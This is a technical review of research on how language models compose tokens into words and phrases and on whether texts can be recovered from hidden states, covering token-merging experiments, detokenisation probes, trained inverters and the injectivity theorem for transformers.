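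The low figures at 100% depth also result largely from the design, because merging tokens before the final position can no longer affect the answer.

Aljaafari and colleagues report that last-token pooling lowers scores by more than 90 points in early layers "across models", and they argue that other researchers rely too much on a word's last token to summarize its meaning. Their tables show a drop that large at 1% depth for Gemma-2B and the two Llama models, but a drop of only 15 to 23 points for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5.

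The start-of-text token may explain this difference. Llama and Gemma normally place one before the first word, while GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 normally don't. Transformers often direct much of their attention to the first position, whatever it contains. If CAP grouped the start token with the first word, last-token pooling would delete the start token from every prompt.

The share of positions removed by merging fits this explanation. On definitions, it is 10% for Llama3-8B but 3% for Qwen2.5-3B, although both have large vocabularies that keep most common words whole. One extra merge in a prompt of about 14 tokens would produce a difference of this size. But the paper doesn't describe how the start token was handled, so this explanation is a guess.

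### Merging whole phrases

Phrase-level merging does far more damage. The following drops are for mean pooling on the inverse dictionary task, again before fine-tuning.

| Depth | GPT-2 large, words | GPT-2 large, phrases | Qwen2.5-3B, words | Qwen2.5-3B, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.15 | 89.91 | 12.27 | 94.37 |
| 25% | 4.94 | 78.18 | 8.59 | 89.89 |
| 75% | 2.62 | 42.06 | 4.00 | 74.71 |
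| 100% | 0.12 | 24.22 | 0.40 | 62.21 |

The paper omits phrase-level figures for Gemma and Llama because merging left their outputs unusable.

Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge that the parser's phrases may not match the groups a model uses internally. They consider this mismatch informative because a model that organised text into human-like phrases should still work when those phrases are merged. But the merging may be too drastic to test this. If the experiments used the same parsing level as the researchers' check of Benepar, "a domesticated animal that barks is called a" becomes two vectors, one for the definition and one for "is called a". A model could interpret the phrase correctly by collecting information from "domesticated", "animal" and "barks" separately at the final position, yet fail the test because it never needed a single vector for the whole definition.

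At 100% depth, most of the damage comes from overwriting the model's prediction, so these figures are weak evidence about how the model represents phrases. A phrase such as "is called a" includes the final position, which holds the prediction. Mean pooling blends the state there with the states at "is" and "called", which lowers Qwen2.5-3B's score by 62.21 points and GPT-2 large's by 24.22. Last-token pooling keeps the final state intact, and the scores fall by only 2.38 and 2.09 points, respectively.

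### Comparing definitions, synonyms and hypernyms

Word-level merging hurts performance relatively little on definitions but severely on the other two tasks. The table shows the drop with mean pooling at 25% depth, with the average share of positions removed in brackets.

| Model | Inverse dictionary | Synonym | Hypernym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 4.94 (3%) | 97.63 (27%) | 98.75 (26%) |
| Gemma-2B | 16.20 (9%) | 97.46 (19%) | 90.58 (30%) |
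| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.59 (3%) | 89.91 (12%) | 96.32 (19%) |
| Llama3-8B | 5.87 (10%) | 83.50 (21%) | 76.97 (28%) |

The prompts for the synonym and hypernym tasks are much shorter, so merging a single word removes a larger share of the sequence. The results therefore may not mean that models combine the pieces of a word later in these tasks.

Aljaafari and colleagues argue that the number of removed positions can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, and their tables support this. Llama3-8B loses more positions on hypernyms than on synonyms but loses fewer correct answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B loses 9% of its positions on the synonym task, about the same as Llama3-8B on definitions, but its accuracy falls by 91.15 points, compared with 5.87 for Llama3-8B.

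The merged word's contribution to the answer probably matters more. A definition usually contains several clues, and the experiments with scrambled descriptions showed that a large model can often name an object from the words without their order. If merging spoils "domesticated", then "animal" and "barks" still point to "dog", whereas in "guama is a type of", only "guama" identifies the answer.

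The given word also comes first in the synonym and hypernym prompts, so merging its tokens always alters the start of the sequence. That alone could be harmful if the model relies on the first position. In many transformers, the vector at that position has a much larger norm than the others, so averaging it with the word's other states would leave little of the word's own content.

The comparison therefore confounds the type of relation with the length of the prompt, the number of clues and the position of the merged word. A fairer test could add neutral text before the synonym and hypernym prompts, and keep only definitions whose most informative word is the one the tokeniser splits.

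### Model size

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that larger models are more fragile. They compare two Qwen2.5 models on definitions at 25% depth, where the 1.5B model loses an average of 10.03 points over the four pooling rules and the 3B model loses 13.55. They note an exception in Llama3, where the 3B model is more vulnerable than the 8B model. With mean pooling at the same depth, the 3B model loses 8.08 points and the 8B model loses 5.87.

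The other tasks have more exceptions. These are the drops at 75% depth:

| Model | Synonym, mean | Synonym, last token | Hypernym, mean | Hypernym, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94.23 | 14.69 | 91.16 | 1.87 |
| GPT-2 large | 27.59 | 36.42 | 29.85 | 5.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 66.32 | 43.92 | 77.96 | 11.65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.21 | 32.48 | 18.72 | 22.80 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69.60 | 37.22 | 71.45 | 9.43 |
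| Gemma-2B | 60.66 | 68.11 | 80.06 | 27.65 |
| Llama3-3B | 39.30 | 73.11 | 24.47 | 40.03 |
| Llama3-8B | 50.55 | 74.98 | 24.39 | 37.32 |

With mean pooling, GPT-2 small is far more fragile than GPT-2 large on both tasks. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the middle-sized model is the most robust, and the two Llama models drop by almost the same amount on hypernyms. Since each model also answers a different set of items, the data don't support a general rule about size.

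Fine-tuning usually reduces the drops. On the synonym task, mean pooling at 25% depth lowers Qwen2.5-3B's score by 89.91 points before fine-tuning and 42.78 after. Llama3-8B's drop rises slightly at that depth, from 83.50 to 85.75, but falls from 50.55 to 30.29 at 75% depth. Fine-tuning may make a model's representations of words more robust, but training on the task may also make the model more confident in its answers, which would make them harder to disrupt.

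### Three controls

To check whether the unfamiliarity of merged vectors causes the errors, Aljaafari and colleagues tested three variants of word-level CAP:

- preserved norm: rescale the merged vector to the length of the original vectors
- random grouping: merge random groups of tokens instead of the pieces of a word
- broadcast: copy the merged vector to every position of the word, so that the sequence keeps its length

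They ran the controls only on definitions, with three fine-tuned models at two depths. The table shows the remaining accuracy, in percent, averaged over the four pooling rules.

| Model and depth | Standard CAP | Preserved norm | Random grouping | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 25% | 67.4 | 58.5 | 23.8 | 21.2 |
| Gemma-2B, 75% | 80.5 | 79.96 | 48.0 | 32.0 |
| Llama3-3B, 25% | 68.9 | 67.11 | 39.0 | 3.0 |
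| Llama3-3B, 75% | 85.1 | 82.9 | 77.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-2 large, 25% | 92.3 | 94.95 | 37.0 | 9.7 |
| GPT-2 large, 75% | 96.7 | 96.6 | 77.9 | 6.2 |

Averaging over the merging rules hides large differences between them. At 25% depth, for example, the fine-tuned Llama3-3B loses about 6 points with the mean or the sum but 90 with the last token.

Rescaling the merged vector makes little difference except in Gemma-2B at 25% depth, so the vector's length is probably not the main cause of the errors. Its direction could still be unusual.

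Random grouping does worse than word grouping in every row. Aljaafari and colleagues interpret this as proof that the drops under CAP come from sensitivity to linguistic structure, not from the unfamiliarity of merged vectors. But if merging "m", "amm" and "al" harms a model's performance less than merging unrelated neighbours, the model seems to encode words at least partly as units, which fits less well with their main argument.

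Both interpretations depend on random grouping having merged as many tokens as word grouping did, which the paper doesn't specify. Random grouping appears to have merged more. In GPT-2 large at 25% depth, it left 37.0% of answers correct, so it must have changed at least 63% of the prompts. By the estimate above, fewer than half of the prompts contain a split word for standard CAP to merge. Part of the gap may therefore come from the amount of merging rather than the word boundaries. Random groups also tend to combine tokens that each carry a separate clue, such as "animal" and "barks", which would lose information even in a model that doesn't represent words as units.

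The broadcast results are harder to explain. Copying a merged vector to all positions of a word should change nothing in prompts without split words, yet GPT-2 large gets more than 90% of the items wrong. Either the fine-tuned model's items contain many more split words than the removal figures suggest, or the procedure also altered other positions. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models rely on detailed features spread over several tokens, but the experiment needs checking before it can support this.

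### The deferred-integration account

*Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* concludes that models combine meaning across the depth of the network rather than at any particular layer. The 2024 version, *Interpreting token compositionality in LLMs*, makes the stronger claim that no specific layer integrates tokens into unified representations. That version used only the sum, mean and maximum to merge tokens.

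To explain the results, Aljaafari and colleagues propose that training gives models a reason to delay integration. Let Y be the next token and R(l) the hidden states at layer l. The information that the states carry about the next token is

I(Y; R(l)) = H(Y) − H(Y | R(l))

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | R(l)) is the uncertainty that remains once the states are known. Training directly reduces this remaining uncertainty only at the last layer. Earlier layers receive no separate reward for predicting the next token, so they can pass on the details of individual tokens for later layers to combine.

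Merging the states of two neighbouring tokens loses little if they contain mostly the same information. The researchers also argue that tokenisers reduce this overlap by turning common combinations into single tokens, so the remaining tokens each carry separate information. In this account, early merging does the most damage because it forces the model to integrate tokens before it has had enough layers to do so properly.

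The account is plausible, but Aljaafari and colleagues don't measure the information shared between tokens or between layers and outputs. They also cite the data processing inequality. For layers p < q < r, it states that

I(R(p); R(r)) ≤ I(R(p); R(q))

so a later layer can't carry more information about layer p than an intermediate one does. This is true of any network in which each layer depends only on the one before, including a model that combines all its tokens in the second layer. It therefore doesn't favour late integration over early integration.

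The claim about tokenisers is also too strong. Byte-pair encoding, the usual method, merges the most frequent pairs and doesn't directly minimise shared information. The pieces of a rare word can still predict each other very well. For example, "al" is one of the few likely continuations after "m" and "amm".

Large drops at 1% depth don't distinguish the two possibilities either, because a model that combined the pieces of a word in its first five layers would also show a large drop if CAP merged them before it had begun. Later depths are more informative. On definitions, Llama3-8B's drop with mean pooling shrinks from 24.99 points at 1% depth to 5.87 at 25%, which suggests that the model has done most of the necessary processing of split words by about the eighth layer.

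The paper describes the drops as cumulative information loss. This conflicts with the proof that hidden states almost surely determine the input, unless "information" here means information that the later layers can use. If the deferred-integration account is right, a different training objective might help. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas propose one in *CARMA* that adds terms for mutual information and for stability from layer to layer.

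### How models assemble a word from its pieces

Other researchers have looked directly at the last token of split words, and their findings suggest that models assemble most words early, a process they call detokenisation. The last token is the natural place for this in a decoder-only model because it is the first position that can use information from the entire word.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to recover nearby tokens from the hidden states of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. One probe, for example, predicts the previous token from the hidden state at the current position. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", so at "astern" this probe should predict "he". On the last tokens of split words from Wikipedia, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers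 for both the preceding tokens and the current one. The same happened at the end of names such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens.

They interpret this erasure as a trace of the model replacing the pieces with a representation of the whole. As with any failed probe, the information may remain in another form. Still, the change occurs at the ends of words and names, which suggests that the model treats these positions differently.

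Feucht and colleagues also used the erasure to search text for sequences that a model treats as units. In Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the sequences they found in Wikipedia articles were words or names split into several tokens, compared with only 5% in Llama-3-8b. They suggest that Llama 3, whose token vocabulary is four times larger, needs such units more for longer expressions than for words. The method missed nearly all split words in both models, so it can't produce a complete list of the units a model uses.

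If the hidden state at a word's last token represents the whole word, a model should be able to read the word from that state alone. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues tested this in *From Tokens to Words* (2024) by inserting the state into a new prompt that asks the model to repeat a word twice. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama2-7B (2023, 32 layers) reproduced 64% of the words that its tokenizer naturally splits. It reproduced 77.4% from at least one layer. The remaining 22.6% may not have a unified representation, or the model might have one that it can't repeat on request.

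Kaplan and colleagues also examined the attention and feedforward parts of each layer. The last piece of a word attends unusually strongly to the preceding pieces in the first two or three layers, and attends to them little afterwards. The feedforward networks then add a representation of the word to the hidden state. When the researchers removed the feedforward outputs that matched the whole word, they could identify the word from the hidden state in 18% of cases, down from 85%. Removing the same number of random outputs had almost no effect.

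In another experiment, they added split words to Llama2-7B's vocabulary as single tokens, initializing each new entry with either the state at the last piece or the mean of the pieces' embeddings. On Wikipedia text, the model correctly predicted the new tokens 17.1% of the time with the first method and 7.1% with the second. Overall accuracy was 51.9% and 47.3%, respectively, compared with 52.2% for the original model. This matters for CAP because it suggests that models don't combine pieces by averaging them. Mean pooling can therefore cause a large drop even when the last piece already represents the word.

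A follow-up, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026), identifies the steps more precisely. It artificially splits words that are normally single tokens. Near the end of the network, it measures the cosine similarity between the state at the last piece and the model's own state for the intact word. The model reassembles some words, such as "poor" from "po" and "or", but does poorly with others, such as "error" from "err" and "or".

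"Poor" and "error" both end in the piece "or", so any difference between them at that position must arrive through attention. In Llama2-7B, Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at "or" from the run on "poor" into the run on "error". At the second layer, copying in this way closed 53% of the gap between the runs, averaged over 6,409 word pairs, and shifted the result towards the word whose output was copied. They also tested pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food". For these, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the feedforward output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information about the earlier pieces to the last position, and the feedforward network combines it with the piece already there.

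Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, which came from eight families. Models with rotary position encodings, which let attention use relative positions directly, needed one to five layers to close 80% of the gap. Models that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten. Longer words needed more layers, but even words split into six pieces needed only about six in Llama2-7B. All these words also exist as single tokens, so the study leaves open whether models assemble words the tokenizer normally splits in the same way.

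Models also seem to use the assembled words. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three open models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions split into single characters. At the best layer, between 51% and 97% of the original tokens were recoverable from the hidden states, depending on the model and the dataset. This is a generous count, since it includes any token that was among the top five candidates at any position. When Yang and colleagues removed the recovered words' directions from the hidden states, starting in the early layers, the models answered far fewer questions correctly. Starting in later layers had little effect, presumably because the models had already used the words.

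These experiments make it unlikely that models postpone all integration to the later layers. But they concern words, and models may combine words into phrases much more gradually. Some of CAP's own results also support the role of the last token. On the hypernym task at 75% depth, keeping only the last piece of each word lowers GPT-2 small's score by 1.87 points, while averaging the pieces lowers it by 91.16. For Qwen2.5-3B, the drops are 9.43 and 71.45 points. By that depth, these models can perform the task without the earlier pieces, and the averaging itself seems to cause most of the loss.

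The results at 25% depth are harder to explain if words are assembled early. At that depth, around the ninth layer, last-token pooling lowers Qwen2.5-3B's score on hypernyms by 94.36 points, although models with its type of position encoding should have assembled most words by the fifth layer. The later layers may still use the word's earlier pieces, or the model may fail because the merge removes the first position of the prompt. Repeating the experiment with the split word in the middle of the prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

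## Reconstructing text by copying or with a trained decoder

Reconstruction tasks test whether hidden states preserve the text itself, whereas the word tasks test whether they support an answer about meaning. Researchers ask a model to repeat text that is still in its prompt, ask it to restore masked words, or train a separate decoder to recover the text from hidden states or outputs alone. These tests measure different things, so a high score on one does little to predict scores on the others.

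### Repeating text and restoring masked words

Aljaafari and colleagues define the first two tests in the appendix to their 2026 paper. In exact sequence autoencoding, the model receives a sentence S of n tokens and has to produce

Ŝ = argmax P(s | S), over all s in Vⁿ

where Vⁿ is the set of all sequences of n tokens. In exact word reconstruction, it receives a corrupted version C instead:

Ŝ = argmax P(s | C), over all s in Vⁿ

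The corruption can mask, delete or replace parts of the sentence, and the paper uses masking. In both tasks, an answer is correct only if it has the same tokens as the original in the same order.

The paper reports no scores for either task, and its limitations section leaves explicit reconstruction to future work. The earlier version, *Interpreting token compositionality in LLMs*, lists only the three word tasks and also defers reconstruction. So we don't know how merging tokens affects a model's ability to reproduce its input.

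No model could compute these formulas directly, because even for a sentence of eight GPT-2 tokens, Vⁿ contains about 4 × 10³⁷ sequences. In practice the model would generate one token at a time, and greedy decoding can miss the most probable sequence.

Masked reconstruction and autoencoding also have different maximum scores. Suppose a researcher masks the last word of "a domesticated animal that barks", and that in real text this gap contains "barks" 40% of the time and each other word less often. The best possible model would always answer "barks" and be right 40% of the time. The masked word was never in the input, so no hidden state could have preserved it. Masked reconstruction therefore measures how predictable the text is and how well the model has learned the language. In autoencoding, the input contains every token, so a program that only copies its input would get a perfect score.

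### Why copying reveals little about a layer

To copy "a domesticated animal that barks", a model has to produce the right next token five times. The original stays in the context, so at each step an attention head can find the point the copy has reached and fetch the one token that follows. A model could therefore copy perfectly even if each hidden state encoded only its own token, and successful copying wouldn't show which layer supplied the tokens.

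Altering a layer makes the test more informative. For example, one could merge the pieces of "mammal" at layer 10 and ask the model to repeat the word. A failure would raise the same doubts as in the word tasks, and a success might only mean that attention had already copied the pieces elsewhere.

Another option is to give the decoder vectors in place of the text. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained small models in which an encoder compresses each chunk of 256 tokens into one vector, and a decoder has to reproduce 512 tokens using these vectors. In the ordinary copy test, the decoder also receives all the correct preceding tokens at each step, while in the "blank copy" test it receives only the vectors. The table shows the percentage of tokens each model predicted correctly.

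| Training | Next token of ordinary text | Copy | Blank copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction only | 43.15 | 43.65 | |
| Next-token prediction and copying | 42.07 | 86.1 | |
| Next-token prediction and blank copying | 41.5 | | 50.6 |

The model that scores 43.65% on copying is almost entirely guessing from the preceding words, because it predicts 43.15% of tokens even when it has nothing to copy. Encoders trained this way also failed the blank copy test when Badger froze them and trained only the decoder. A model without any memory would score close to zero on that test, so a score of 50.6% there is much better evidence that a model retains the text than 43.65% on ordinary copying.

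### Word-content probes

Researchers tested whether a sentence's vector reveals which words the sentence contains before they tried to recover whole texts from vectors. Yossi Adi and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to decide, from a sentence's vector and a word's vector, whether the word occurred in the sentence. Alexis Conneau and colleagues (2018) chose 1,000 words and collected sentences that each contained exactly one of them. Their probe had to identify that word from the sentence's vector, so random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time.

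Both tests are much easier than reconstruction. Even an average of a sentence's word vectors, which ignores word order, can do well on them. Adi and colleagues therefore added a test in which the classifier had to decide which of two words came first. It beat chance even with averaged vectors, because some words usually come before others in English. Part of its accuracy therefore came from regularities of the language, and more powerful models trained to read vectors can rely on these much more.

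These studies examined vectors for whole sentences, mostly from recurrent networks and other designs that predate today's language models. The closest equivalent for decoder-only models is the set of probes Feucht and colleagues used to recover neighbouring tokens from a single hidden state.

### Reconstructing names from one hidden state

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tried to recover names of several tokens, using the language model itself as the reader:

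1. They ran the model on news sentences from CoNLL-2003, a dataset with labelled names, and saved the hidden state at the last token of each name, such as "tower" in "Eiffel tower".
2. They inserted this state into a new run of the model, at the point where a token's embedding would normally enter, together with a trained vector that serves as the instruction to write out the name.
3. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the entire name.

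They trained one instruction vector for each layer and left the model unchanged. In Phi-2, a Microsoft model from 2023, each vector has 2,560 numbers, far too few to store the 7,820 different names in the training data, so knowledge of particular names has to come from the saved state or the model.

The researchers tested open models from 2023 and 2024 with up to 7 billion parameters, and the best of them recovered up to about 65% of the names. In another version of the test, the model also received the original text and could copy the name from it. As a control, the researchers replaced the names with random three-token stretches of text and trained new instruction vectors. Three tokens is the median length of a name in the data. These are the exact-match rates for Phi-2 at its best layers:

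| What the model receives | Names | Random stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state only | 64% | 9% |
| Hidden state and original text | 93% | 19% |

Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token's state doesn't generally contain the whole name, and that a model can copy the missing parts from the context when needed. They add that models have specific mechanisms for names.

The gap between 64% and 9% is weaker evidence for such mechanisms than the 19% result, because a model can often predict the beginning of a name from its ending but can't do this for an arbitrary stretch of text. For the 19% result, the original text was available, so the model only had to copy the marked token and the two before it. Its failure suggests that it can detect where a name begins but has no comparable way to count back two tokens. It may also have failed because a single instruction vector is a poor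 way to convey "copy three tokens".

The researchers also tested the last token's embedding before any layer had processed it, and Phi-2 still produced 33% of the names. This embedding contains nothing about the preceding tokens. Roughly 13% of the names are a single token, so at least 20 percentage points must come from guessing the rest of a name from its ending. By this measure, the model's layers add about 31 points, bringing the total to 64%.

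The effect of frequency is also consistent with recall from memory. Using counts from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, Morand and colleagues found that a name's frequency affected recovery more than its number of tokens did, so a long, famous name was easier to recover than a short, obscure one.

Some wrong answers preserve much of the meaning. Phi-2 turned "Rangoon" into "Yangon", the current name of the same city, and "Alba Berlin", a basketball club, into "Berlin". It also turned "Guenther Huber" into "Peter Huber" and "Roberto Mancini" into "Carlo Mazzone", another Italian name from football. Here the state seems to have specified the kind of name, or part of it, and the model filled in a plausible candidate.

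The model can write out almost any name of reasonable length, even a rare one, from a single vector. The researchers showed this by starting from random noise and adjusting the vector until the model produced a chosen name. The procedure still fails on rare names because ordinary processing often doesn't store them in the vector in a form the model can read.

They also tried averaging the states of all the tokens in a name, which improved reconstruction even at the embedding layer, where the score rose from 33% to 51%. Averaged embeddings contain every token but not their order, and the model once produced "YALIT" for "ITALY". However, averaging made it harder for a linear map to predict related facts, such as a landmark's country.

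### Trained inverters for whole texts

A trained inverter works like a trained probe, except that it predicts the entire text instead of one property of it.

John Morris and colleagues published two inverters in 2023. One is trained to recover text from its embedding, a vector that search systems use to compare passages. It guesses the text, computes the embedding of that guess, and uses the difference from the target embedding to revise it. After repeated revisions, it recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. The other inverter is trained to recover a prompt from the probabilities a language model assigns to the next token. With Llama 2 7B, it recovered 27% of prompts exactly. Murtaza Nazir and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities from several successive output steps instead of one, and in one test raised exact recovery from 17% to 60%.

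These results show that a few vectors can contain a great deal of information about a short text, but Badger found that recovery is much worse for longer and more varied texts. He trained a decoder to reconstruct the text from the last layer's hidden state at the last token, limiting training to about 24 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. The table shows the percentage of tokens recovered. FineWeb is a collection of web pages, and FineMath is a collection of mathematical web pages.

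| Model and text | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (2018), FineWeb | 40.2 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 5.96 |
| Llama 3, 1B (2024), FineWeb | 34.8 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.30 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B (2025), FineWeb | 35.7 | 12.7 | 6.62 | 5.61 |
| BERT-large (2018), FineMath | 72.3 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 9.6 |

Token accuracy is a more lenient measure than exact match. If a decoder got 99% of tokens right and its errors were independent, it would reproduce 72% of 32-token passages perfectly (0.99³²), but only 0.6% of 512-token passages.

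The scores for 512 tokens are close to the minimum. In a related experiment with small models that Badger trained himself, decoders recovered 4.67% of tokens from the states of models with random weights. Two different architectures gave exactly this figure, so the decoders were probably outputting the most common token regardless of the state. Training the models on next-token prediction raised the scores only to 5.01% and 5.48%.

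Badger argues that next-token prediction gives a model little reason to store its whole input in one vector, since the next token usually depends on only a few earlier ones. When he trained small models as autoencoders to compress 256 tokens into one vector and restore them, they recovered 95.4% and 99.6% of the tokens, so one vector can hold a text of this length. His results for ordinary models show only that the last position doesn't contain a readable copy of the input. The models haven't necessarily forgotten it, because attention can still use the states at the other positions.

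A low score can also result from a weak decoder. Badger tested for this by freezing an autoencoder's encoder and training a new decoder for it. With 512 tokens, the transformer's original decoder recovered 43.3% of the tokens and the new one recovered 33.5%, so the new decoder missed almost a quarter of what the original could recover. A low score also doesn't mean that different texts lead to the same state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that they almost never do, and a search over possible inputs can recover the text even when a decoder fails.

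### Separating what the decoder reads from what it guesses

A trained decoder learns both how to interpret the hidden state and what texts are usually like, and its score reflects both. If it recovers "barks" after "a domesticated animal that", the hidden state may have encoded the word, or it may have encoded only that the text was about dogs, with the decoder supplying the verb.

Morand and colleagues applied their method to every token in "The City of Lights iconic landmark", and the results illustrate the problem. At "landmark", Phi-2's last layer gave "Eiffel Tower", which the text never mentions. The model may have inferred this during the original run or while processing the inserted state. At "of", where the input so far was only "The City of", the last layer gave "City of Edmonton". Nothing in the text points to Edmonton, so the model completed the phrase from its general knowledge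 at some stage.

The most direct remedy is to train a second decoder that doesn't receive the state and compare the two. Let L be a decoder's average loss per token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token. Then

gain = L(without the state) − L(with the state)

and everything that the decoder knows about language by itself cancels out, at least if the two decoders are equally well trained. Giving the decoder the state of a different text would also expose guessing, because any words that it still got right couldn't have come from the right state.

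Badger's second measure, the entropy ratio, uses a weaker baseline:

ratio = 1 − L(with the state) / L(uniform)

L(uniform) is the loss from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which is about 9.03 for the tokeniser in his small models. A decoder can easily beat this by learning that "the" is more common than "guama". The ratio was 0.264 for an untrained transformer and 0.31 for one trained on next-token prediction, so most of the second figure doesn't reflect anything the model learned to store.

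The remaining difference is still considerable over a whole text. The losses behind these ratios are 6.643 and 6.214 nats per token, a difference of 0.429. Over 512 tokens, this adds up to about 220 nats, or 317 bits. That would be enough in principle to distinguish a text from every other text ever written, although the decoder predicts only about one token in 20 correctly. The state may well specify the topic and style in some detail without specifying the words.

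Random token strings are a harder test, because knowing a language doesn't help to predict them. Badger's autoencoders, which restored web text almost perfectly, had a far higher loss on random tokens. When he tried to train new autoencoders on random tokens, they didn't improve at all. The first autoencoders must therefore have relied on regularities in text to compress it. Encoding 256 random tokens from a vocabulary of 8,000 takes about 3,300 bits, while ordinary prose of the same length takes far fewer because much of it is predictable.

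The difference between web pages and mathematical pages probably has a similar explanation. The same BERT model gave 40.2% on 16 tokens of web text and 72.3% on 16 tokens of mathematical text. Badger attributes this to mathematical text being less varied and therefore easier to reconstruct. BERT's states might also contain more information about mathematical pages, but the scores alone can't establish that. Badger explains Morris and colleagues' success with conversational prompts the same way, and notes that their inverter did worse on prompts unlike its training data.

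Random strings also have a drawback, because the model that produces the hidden states has never seen anything like them. A failed reconstruction may mean that the model processed them badly, even if it retains ordinary text well. A fairer test might use normal sentences with a few unlikely words, such as "a domesticated animal that hums". The decoder should return "hums" if it reads the word from the hidden state and "barks" if it guesses. Rare names and arbitrary numbers would also work, and scoring them separately would keep easy words such as "the" and "of" from hiding the failures.

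## Recovering the exact input by search

Searching for the exact prompt avoids relying on a trained decoder's predictions, which may be wrong, but the result is certain only if no other prompt produces the same hidden states.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, by Giorgos Nikolaou and five colleagues (October 2025, later at ICLR 2026), proves that such collisions have probability zero under certain assumptions. It also describes SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from hidden states without any training.

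### The theorem

Let r(s; θ) be the hidden state at the last token of prompt s, after the last layer of a model with weights θ. According to the theorem, with probability 1,

if s ≠ s′, then r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. The probability refers to the random weights that the model starts from. The theorem has these assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer with at least one attention head in each layer and at least four numbers in each hidden state.
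- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every operation in the network is real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness.
- The starting weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

A transformer can give different prompts different representations even though some of its parts send different inputs to the same output. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales vectors, so (1, −1) and (2, −2) come out almost identical. But the model only has to separate a finite number of prompts, not the whole continuum of possible vectors. It represents them in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where randomly placed points practically never coincide.

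The theorem is stated for the last layer, but it also covers the complete set of hidden states at any earlier layer, because the model computes the final state from that set. Two prompts with identical sets at layer 10 would therefore have identical final states. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to the last token's state at each layer separately.

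### Why collisions have probability zero

Suppose a model has two tokens, "dog" and "cat", and its only weights are one number for each token, p and q. If the hidden state is that number, the two prompts collide when p = q. On a plot of all pairs (p, q), the collisions form a diagonal line. A line has no area, so a point chosen at random from the plane has probability zero of landing on it. The proof shows that the weights that cause collisions in a full transformer likewise have zero volume, although the space of weights has millions or billions of dimensions.

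The argument starts with real-analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, as are their sums, products and compositions, and their quotients when the denominator is never zero. Matrix multiplication and softmax are therefore real-analytic, and so is layer normalisation, because it adds a small positive constant before dividing. Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that they are all real-analytic.

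For two different prompts s and s′, the squared distance between their states is

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

This is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line in the plane. The proof needs this kind of smoothness, which ReLU, an older activation function, lacks. ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so it is zero on half the number line without being zero everywhere.

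One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts end in different tokens, one can give those tokens different embeddings and make every layer add nothing. If the prompts differ in length, different position vectors have the same effect. If they differ only earlier, as "a tame animal" and "a wild animal" do, one can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first difference and copies information about the token there. The argument only requires that such weights exist, even though a model with them would be useless.

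The set of weights for which a given pair of prompts collides therefore has measure zero. There are finitely many pairs, so the union of these sets also has measure zero, and random starting weights fall outside it with probability 1.

Training could still produce a collision if it moved many starting points onto the same thin set. A gradient descent step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. Suppose there is a single weight and L(θ) = θ²/2. The gradient is θ, so each step multiplies the weight by 1 − η. With η = 0.1, each step shrinks an interval of starting values by a tenth but leaves it an interval, whereas η = 1 sends every starting value to exactly 0.

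Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, for a language model's loss and step sizes below 1, a training step can lose volume in this way only on a set of weights of measure zero. Everywhere else, the step may stretch or squeeze the space of weights but is locally reversible. Weights that start spread over a volume therefore stay that way after any finite number of steps. The same holds if each step uses only a batch of the training data, however the batches are chosen.

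### Exceptions to the theorem

A model can be constructed to have collisions. If two tokens have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other changes nothing. Nikolaou and colleagues also mention a model in which two position vectors are equal and the remaining weights suppress all other information about position. Both cases require deliberately chosen weights.

The way a model represents positions can create another exception. The formal model in the proof adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, as GPT-2 does. Llama and Qwen instead use rotary encodings, which affect how much attention each position receives but not the content that attention moves. If such a model has no start-of-text token, the prompts "dog" and "dog dog" end in the same state at every layer, whatever the model's parameters are. This is because attention at every position averages identical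 vectors, which gives the same result for any attention weights, so the feedforward network also receives the same input at every position.

A start-of-text token such as Llama's removes this collision. The exception is limited to prompts that repeat a single token, but it means that smooth activation functions alone aren't enough for the theorem to apply. Von Strauss allows for such cases by stating that either every choice of weights produces some collision or almost none does.

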